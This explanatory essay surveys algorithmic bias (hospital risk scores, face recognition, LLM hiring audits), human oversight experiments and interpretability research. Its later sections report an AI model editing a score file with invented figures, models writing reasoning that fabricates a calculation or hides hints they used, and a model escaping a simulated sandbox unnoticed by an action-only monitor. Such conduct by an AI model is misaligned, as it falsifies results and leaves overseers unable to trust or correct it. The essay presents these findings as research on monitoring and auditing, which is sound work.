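American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. The software marked patients for automatic enrolment if their risk scores were in the top 3 per cent. For the rest of the top 45 per cent, the patient's own doctor considered whether the programme would help.

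The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their actual health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients in effect had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

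The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year, and on that measure it treated Black and White patients almost alike. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias came from the difference between spending and need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices may each reduce the care that Black patients receive. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs reflected unequal care.

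To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the top 3 per cent were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7 per cent. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those the cost model selected. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from cost alone as the target reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

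This case partly supports human-centred design. A team that had started by asking what patients needed from the programme might have avoided using cost as the target, much as a clinician might have caught Epic's mistake over the timing of sepsis. But non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had all made the same choice, despite having plenty of contact with patients. The researchers found the bias through statistical analysis, and the remedy was to train a similar model on a different target.

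### Face recognition and the limits of better data

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

False negatives and false positives have different causes, according to *FRTE Demographics* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government. False negatives depend heavily on image quality, so poor lighting can raise their rate for dark-skinned people. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. The software may give pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, which can happen if the training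 data contained too few faces from those groups. Because a system normally applies one similarity threshold to everybody, groups with higher scores will have more false positives.

Early audits drew attention to the problem. The best known, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that identifies a person's gender from a photograph, a task related to face recognition. The software was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, whose software was among those tested, balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women. In 2019 NIST reported that most face recognition algorithms also performed differently across demographic groups.

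Accuracy has since improved. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that between 2020 and 2025 the error rate fell by a factor of three in NIST's test of paired photographs and by a factor of five in searches of a large mugshot database.

Large gaps between groups remain. The federation analysed NIST's results from March 2025, in which the two people in each false match were of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Across the ten best systems, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Because these differences multiply, the best system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about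 one in 50 among West African women over 65.

Searches of a whole database are harder to interpret. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example where false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. It also shows a rate for West African women about 19 times that for Eastern European women, and a case where the gap was no more than threefold. NIST warns that these rates depend partly on who is in the database, because a group with more people in it offers more chances for a false match.

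That warning probably explains only a little of the gap. Grother (2026), who works on these tests at NIST, shows in *Face Recognition* that false matches occur mostly between people from the same region. For one algorithm, the false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about one in 24,000 when both came from Poland, one in 1,550 when both came from Ghana, and around one in a million when one came from each country. NIST's database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which alone might raise East Asian women's false alarms by roughly that factor, far short of 200. It held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, yet the West African women still had a higher rate.

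The federation looked at eight companies that had sent NIST at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the differences by region, sex and age. SenseTime's had widened, and the other four had mixed results. Developers can evidently reduce bias when they work on it, but they can also improve overall accuracy without reducing bias. Balanced data may not be enough to remove it either. Some experiments with equal numbers of images from each group still produced unequal results, and one dataset with balanced numbers showed Asian and Indian faces at a larger size than the others.

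The NIST ratios also have weaknesses. Photographs from different countries may have been taken with different lighting or cameras, and a wrongly labelled photograph can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading company told the federation that his firm finds a racial gap of about 1.5 times in practice. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but he also has access to data that NIST lacks.

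The industry's main reply is that error rates can differ greatly between groups and still be very low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a system with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent for Black women, which was ten times the rate for White men but still only one comparison in a thousand. The reply is fair for a phone that compares a face with one stored image. It is much weaker for a search, because at that rate, comparing a Black woman's photograph with those of 10,000 other Black women produces ten false matches on average.

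### How the setting adds to the harm

Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, the company installed it mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. It used poor photographs, did not test the system's accuracy and did not properly train the staff who received the alerts. Employees followed, confronted and searched customers, including an eleven-year-old girl, because of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

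With identical error rates for every group, the software would still have burdened some communities more than others because of where the company had put the cameras. Better software would have produced fewer false alarms, but they would still have affected mostly people from the same neighbourhoods.

Police have made similar mistakes. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving a false match, and most of those arrested were Black. In Robert Williams's case, police searched with a poor surveillance image and then failed to check his alibi. Under the New York police's stricter rules, a match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest. Officers there still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him out of a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

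### Why accuracy does not settle what is fair

Even with good data, a suitable target and careful users, developers would still have to decide what equal treatment means. A system that flags people makes several kinds of error, and when the condition it flags is more common in some groups than in others, it generally cannot make the rates of all these errors equal across groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in 2017, in work on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Four quantities matter:

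- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who really have the condition.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who really have it.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of true cases that the system misses.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags anyway.

These are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

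The false positive rate can be derived by counting. In a group of N people, pN have the condition, and the system flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the product of these two quantities is the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the condition gives the false positive rate.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

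| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of true cases in each. But an innocent or healthy member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The developers could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent to match group A's, while still catching 160 true cases in group B. They would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B, and half of that group's flags would be false.

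Someone must choose which equality matters, and the choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are detained, those who would not have reoffended have a strong claim to equal false positive rates. If they get extra medical care, the worst error is to miss somebody who is ill. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. They chose to ask whether patients with equal scores were equally sick, because the programme they studied existed to help the sick.

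A better model reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 5 per cent for group A and 1.25 per cent for group B. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75, but group A's rate is still four times group B's. That ratio stays the same as long as the PPV and the FNR are equal across groups and the system makes any false positives. A defender of technology-centred design can reasonably say that a small enough difference stops mattering. People again have to judge whether it is small enough for the particular use, but they can do so once, when they design the system, without supervising each decision.

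### Language models and job applicants

Employers now use language models to summarise, score and rank applicants. Researchers usually test these systems by changing only the name on a résumé. *BiasLab* (2026) recounts an audit by Wilson and Caliskan, who had language models match résumés to jobs. The models favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

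Other audits have found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked commercial and open models whether to interview candidates. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably remove the differences. Karvonen and Marks reduced them to 2.5 per cent or less by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender.

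The direction of bias can even vary within one audit. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined the summaries that models write about candidates and scored how strongly the wording suggested agency, or initiative. In a pair of summaries by GPT-4o-mini for the same scientific post, the version under an Asian woman's name mentioned an "innovative" environment and scored 0.97, while the version under a Black man's name mentioned "communicative" aspects of the role and scored 0.06. In a pair written by a Llama model for a chief executive's job, the Black man's summary scored 0.90 and the Asian woman's 0.08. These are extreme examples, chosen to illustrate large gaps, and the wording differs less than the scores do. Still, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so an audit that reports only averages could miss them.

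The audits' results probably differ in large part because the researchers gave the models different tasks, such as ranking documents by how well they match a job description or deciding whom to interview. The audits also used different models, so no single one shows that language models in general discriminate against a particular group. An employer would need to test its own system with its own instructions. Asking the model for advice is no substitute, since *BiasLab* found that every model it tested preferred AI-assisted hiring.

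### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Many rules rely on a person to catch discrimination. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights. Several experiments have tested whether reviewers provide that protection.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without help, and later saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

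The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants' hiring choices showed little bias when they had no AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time and resisted far too seldom to undo the bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this problem.

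However, the experiment's design made the AI's bias hard to resist. The four candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI on any single job never meant choosing a worse candidate, and the pattern became visible only over several jobs. The résumés were also artificial, and nobody's career depended on the result. The experiment is good evidence that people absorb a bias they have no particular reason to question, but weaker evidence about how a recruiter would react to seeing a clearly better candidate rejected.

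In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used real differences between applicants. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan, then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both attributes.

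Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Some chose without AI, some with the fair model and some with the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They favoured women over men and Germans over Italians when they decided without AI. The gender difference disappeared with the fair model, but the bias over nationality remained. They discriminated against both women and Italians with the generic model. Most participants gave the AI's ratings little weight. When it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90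 per cent in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, so blind obedience cannot explain the result. Even weak influence, repeated over many decisions, was enough to change which group was disadvantaged.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

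Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors reviewed patients below the automatic cut-off and could have corrected for the software's bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, so the doctors made little difference. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for all of the shortfall.

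Reviewing face recognition matches is even harder. People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, so they tend to share some of the software's weaknesses. Grother judges algorithms to be far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the person is untrained, tired or new to the demographic group. People may do better with faces they know well, or when a small detail rules out a match. A reviewer without those advantages may overrule correct matches as readily as false ones.

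### The case for auditing the model instead

Opponents of human supervision can argue from these results that a biased model should be compared with the biased person who would otherwise decide. People discriminate without any help from AI, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. Wilson and colleagues found little bias in unaided choices, but they asked volunteers to screen invented candidates, while the professionals were choosing with money at stake.

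A model is also easier to examine than a person. An auditor can run the same résumé through it thousands of times under different names, which would be impractical with a recruiter. If the auditor finds a bias, developers can change the target, the data or the threshold for every future decision. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in an algorithm's highest-risk group by changing its target, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would have been slow and uncertain. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says health care needs AI because people cannot manage millions of variables alone. He also wants developers to check a product for bias before it reaches a patient.

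This argument is strong where auditors have access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had the software's inputs, outputs and target, and they describe such access as rare. Face recognition companies seldom disclose their training data, and they choose whether to submit software to NIST. Correcting a shared model can change every decision at once, but a flaw in it can spread just as widely. If hundreds of firms buy the same flawed hiring model, they can all reject the same people, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms applicants at only one firm.

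Adjustment can also reduce accuracy. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their models, accuracy fell from about 91 per cent to 84.5 per cent. Removing an attribute does not guarantee fairness either, since the health software was biased even though it never used race. And an audit of the model alone cannot detect what users do with its output, as Chen and colleagues point out about automated auditing tools. They recommend that clinicians, ethicists and patients take part at every stage of development, but do not test whether such a team produces less biased systems.

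People can also intervene before a decision is made. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, built a tool called D-BIAS that diagrams the causal links in a dataset. A user who sees a link from gender to getting a job can weaken or delete it, and the tool then generates a new dataset for training. Ghai reports that this improved fairness. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also supports early intervention, at least for gender. The developers who removed gender from the fair model did more to prevent discrimination against women than the 477 professionals who had the chance to overrule the generic one.

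## How far can people see why an AI system gave its answer?

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in the hospital software to what it was trained to predict, without learning how it combined its inputs. Often nobody can learn how a system does this, because a modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers set in training, few of which mean anything on their own. Advocates of human-centred design count this low interpretability as the third failing of AI built for capability, because a person who cannot see why a system produced an output will struggle to judge whether to overrule it.

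Writers on interpretability use the word for four different things:

- A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules.
- A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that somebody applies to a finished model, for instance to highlight the parts of a photograph that affected the result.
- Tracing looks inside a network for the steps of its computation, and tests them by altering them and watching the output.
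- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer.

Only a readable model lays open the whole computation. The rest give a person an account of it, which can be incomplete or false.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models instead of building black boxes and then explaining them. A black box, in her sense, is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that no post-hoc explanation can match such a model in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

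An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a way that a linear model cannot copy, so including race may have improved the linear model's fit even if COMPAS ignores it. COMPAS could still treat groups unequally without using race, as the hospital software did, but a judge who took ProPublica's model as an explanation could have been badly misled about the cause.

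Explanations of image models have a different weakness. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but it does not show how the network used them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

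Her alternative to COMPAS is a model that fits on a few lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises the share of past cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS proves that most of them cannot be the best, and it finds the best one in under a minute.

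On the same data, the list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that people type these in by hand, and small mistakes add up. If each of 130 items has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

Readable rules are also easier to challenge. Anyone can see that this list treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19, and a defence lawyer might well object to that. The list also plainly ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and judges who are unaware of the omission cannot sensibly allow for it when they use the score.

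### Where readable models compete and where they don't

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, though many engineers would say they are. Her evidence is strongest for data in tables where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct false assumptions and errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple ones.

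Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a readable model for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Since the researchers could see the asthma term, they could remove it.

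The comparison with COMPAS does not show that a short list of rules can match the best available model, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without standard machine learning. Rudin also cites studies in which complex machine-learning models predicted reoffending no better than simple ones. That result may be specific to reoffending. If much of it depends on events that no court record contains, using a more complex model would not improve the predictions.

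More complex models may be more accurate than simple ones when the records are richer. Epic's second sepsis model was more complicated and more accurate than the first, though Epic's other changes may explain part of the gain. A 1 per cent difference in accuracy can also matter at the scale of the hospital enrolment software, where it could affect two million patients a year.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, where she accepts that deep learning brought major gains. She holds that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One approach is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. When it classifies a bird, for example, it can show the user which bird's head from the training pictures it matched to the new one. The user can check whether the match looks sensible, but an ordinary opaque network still computes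 how similar the parts are.

Nobody has built a model that a person could read through, such as a list of rules, that can summarise a contract or hold a conversation as a large language model does. Rudin's argument therefore applies to the scoring systems that courts, lenders and hospitals use on tables of data, but not to most of the AI that people now use.

Her stricter policy proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. The weaker one would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Both proposals suit that division, because they would put pressure on the seller of a bail tool and hardly any on the maker of a translation system. She expects commercial resistance, since a company cannot easily charge for a four-line model that anyone may copy. COMPAS would apparently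 be readable if its owner published it. It is opaque because of a business decision, and better technology or a better interface will not change that while the owner keeps the formula secret.

### Tracing the computation inside a language model

Researchers can try to work out what happens inside a language model even when nothing simpler can replace it. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in several unrelated jobs, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by training a "replacement model" that roughly reproduces its activity. The replacement model uses 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers could then draw a graph for a given prompt, showing which features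 had influenced which others on the way to the output.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, could come from two steps of reasoning or from a memorised association, and the graph contained both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, but Dallas also had a direct link to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model then answered Sacramento.

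That experiment is better evidence than a saliency map, because it changes a supposed cause and observes the effect. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what happens in the network. The cases they published are ones where it worked. The graphs also don't explain why the network draws on particular earlier words at each point, which is sometimes what one wants to know.

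Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a later method. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, whether or not the model writes them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The pattern for "spider" is active before it answers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

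Anthropic has used the method to look for misconduct. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the company's auditors asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while it typed the false figures. The words that the method produces still need interpreting, however. For example, the pattern for "realistic" was also active when the model decided on the edit. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an aim of making the invented data look plausible, which is reasonable but still a guess.

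Anthropic calls the method imperfect. It can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit), and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Most of the evidence comes from the company that makes the model, though Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. For now the work requires specialists and full access to the model, so a developer can use it to audit a system before release, but a nurse can't use it to check an alert.

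### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Anybody can read a language model's written reasoning without special tools. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and sometimes it is one. Lindsey and colleagues compared three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku with their traces of the computation. In one, the model was asked for a square root that it could work out, and it computed the answer as its text described. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23423, which it could not work out, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

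In the last case, a user suggested that the answer to the cosine problem was 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. A reader would have seen an orderly derivation. Although these are single examples and the researchers already suspected what they would find, the examples show that written reasoning can be composed to justify a given answer.

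To measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, Anthropic put hints in exam questions in 2025, some correct and some deliberately wrong. An honest account would mention any hint the model used. Among cases where the model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and researchers disagree about how well the test works on newer ones, since a model that ignores the hint has nothing to report.

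Those figures are less damning than they look, because the questions did not require written working and the models could use the hint without mentioning it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the written reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A mathematician's rough paper does not record every thought, but it will show the important steps of a problem too long to do mentally. On this view, written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model could not have done the task without it.

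Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to monitor them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called this reasoning a unique opportunity to check models for an intent to misbehave, and warned that it might not last. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that, in almost every setting tested, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The monitor is usually another AI model, because agents write far more than people could check.

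A year later, the warning looks justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has tracked the properties that make written reasoning useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The clearest measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes.

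Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when instructed to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Watching a model's actions cannot fully replace reading its reasoning. When AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, with a monitor that saw only their actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. This pre-release version, which had its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

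Written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, and this appears to be partly a result of progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without written steps. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Models with lower perplexity were better at unwritten reasoning, and so were models with certain architectural changes. Later training by trial and error, and training on text produced by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI describes these abilities as imperfect measures of how easily a model can be monitored, but it expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models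 grow more intelligent.

The second premise of the human-centred argument is that more capability does not cure the failings. For interpretability, this if anything understates the problem. Greater capability has made models less fragile, but it has also made their written reasoning less dependable, because they can do more steps without writing them down. The hope for a technical solution rests on tracing, and the tools of 2026 can do things that those of early 2025 could not. It is unclear whether they will improve faster than written reasoning becomes less dependable.

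### Do explanations help users?

A reasonably accurate explanation may still fail to improve the decisions of the person who reads it. The early evidence for explainable AI looked encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had improved results only in studies where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In such studies, people could improve their results simply by deferring to the AI more.

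Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw an explanation. People working with the AI were more accurate than either was alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A later analysis that pooled many experiments also found no reliable benefit from explanations.

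An explanation can raise accuracy while weakening human checking. For example, if an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer will lead them to accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. They will get 6 more questions right overall but catch 2 fewer of the AI's 20 errors. A company that reports only the total will conclude that its explanations work and miss the decline in checking.

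People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two facts about a flat or eight, and participants either saw the formula or did not, but the predictions were the same in every version. Participants who saw the short formula were better at anticipating what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice any more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as the price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from how unusual the flat was.

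This is a problem for Rudin's argument but does not refute it. Her best examples involve experts who spend weeks with a model and correct its data, whereas these participants had no training and only a few moments per flat. A formula may help a developer find a fault but hinder someone using the model in a hurry.

Language models make the difficulty worse because they produce fluent explanations for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with either a language model or a search engine. People who used the model's explanations worked faster with similar accuracy, but they tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues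 tested 308 people on answers with and without explanations. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Sources and contradictions both let the reader check the answer without trusting the model. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a similar account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 participants, mostly on solving mazes, they varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze from scratch. People can check a highlighted route through a maze by tracing it, but they cannot tell from highlighted words in a beer review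 whether the writer liked the beer.

### Starting from what the user must decide

Human-centred explainable AI, a term Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl introduced in 2020, means starting from the user's decision and asking what information would help with it. That depends on the user. A defendant may want to know which facts to dispute, while a developer wants to find faults. Rudin describes how researchers found that a network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the network could use the word as a shortcut. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A saliency map can therefore help the people who build a system, even if it misleads the radiologist who uses the system.

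The two sepsis tools show how the approach changes the information clinicians get. Epic's tool broke down each score to explain the model's output, whereas SepsisLab lists the patient's missing laboratory tests. This list explains hardly anything about the neural network behind it, which would be a defect by the usual standards of explainable AI, but it gives clinicians the next step they had lacked.

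In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan and colleagues proposed giving users information from outside the model. Users would see, beside an AI recommendation, what colleagues had done with similar advice and why. A salesperson might learn that a manager had rejected a suggested price because the customer was in financial difficulty, which the model's data did not show. The team discussed a mock-up with 29 people who used or built AI systems, and the participants found the idea useful.

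That is thin evidence, because people also like explanations that mislead them, and their approval in an interview is little indication that their decisions improve. The approach's criticism of explanations designed around the model is sound, and experiments such as Vasconcelos and colleagues' support the idea that an explanation must make checking easier. But these experiments do not show that asking users what they want is a good way to find such an explanation.

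### Would testing be enough?

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London concludes that doctors should require good evidence that AI benefits patients in actual use, as they do for drugs. A plausible account of the mechanism is a poor substitute for that evidence, because many treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients.

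The experiments on explanations strengthen his case. If users cannot tell good outputs from bad ones even when given an explanation, a regulator should prefer a trial to an explanation. Testing revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

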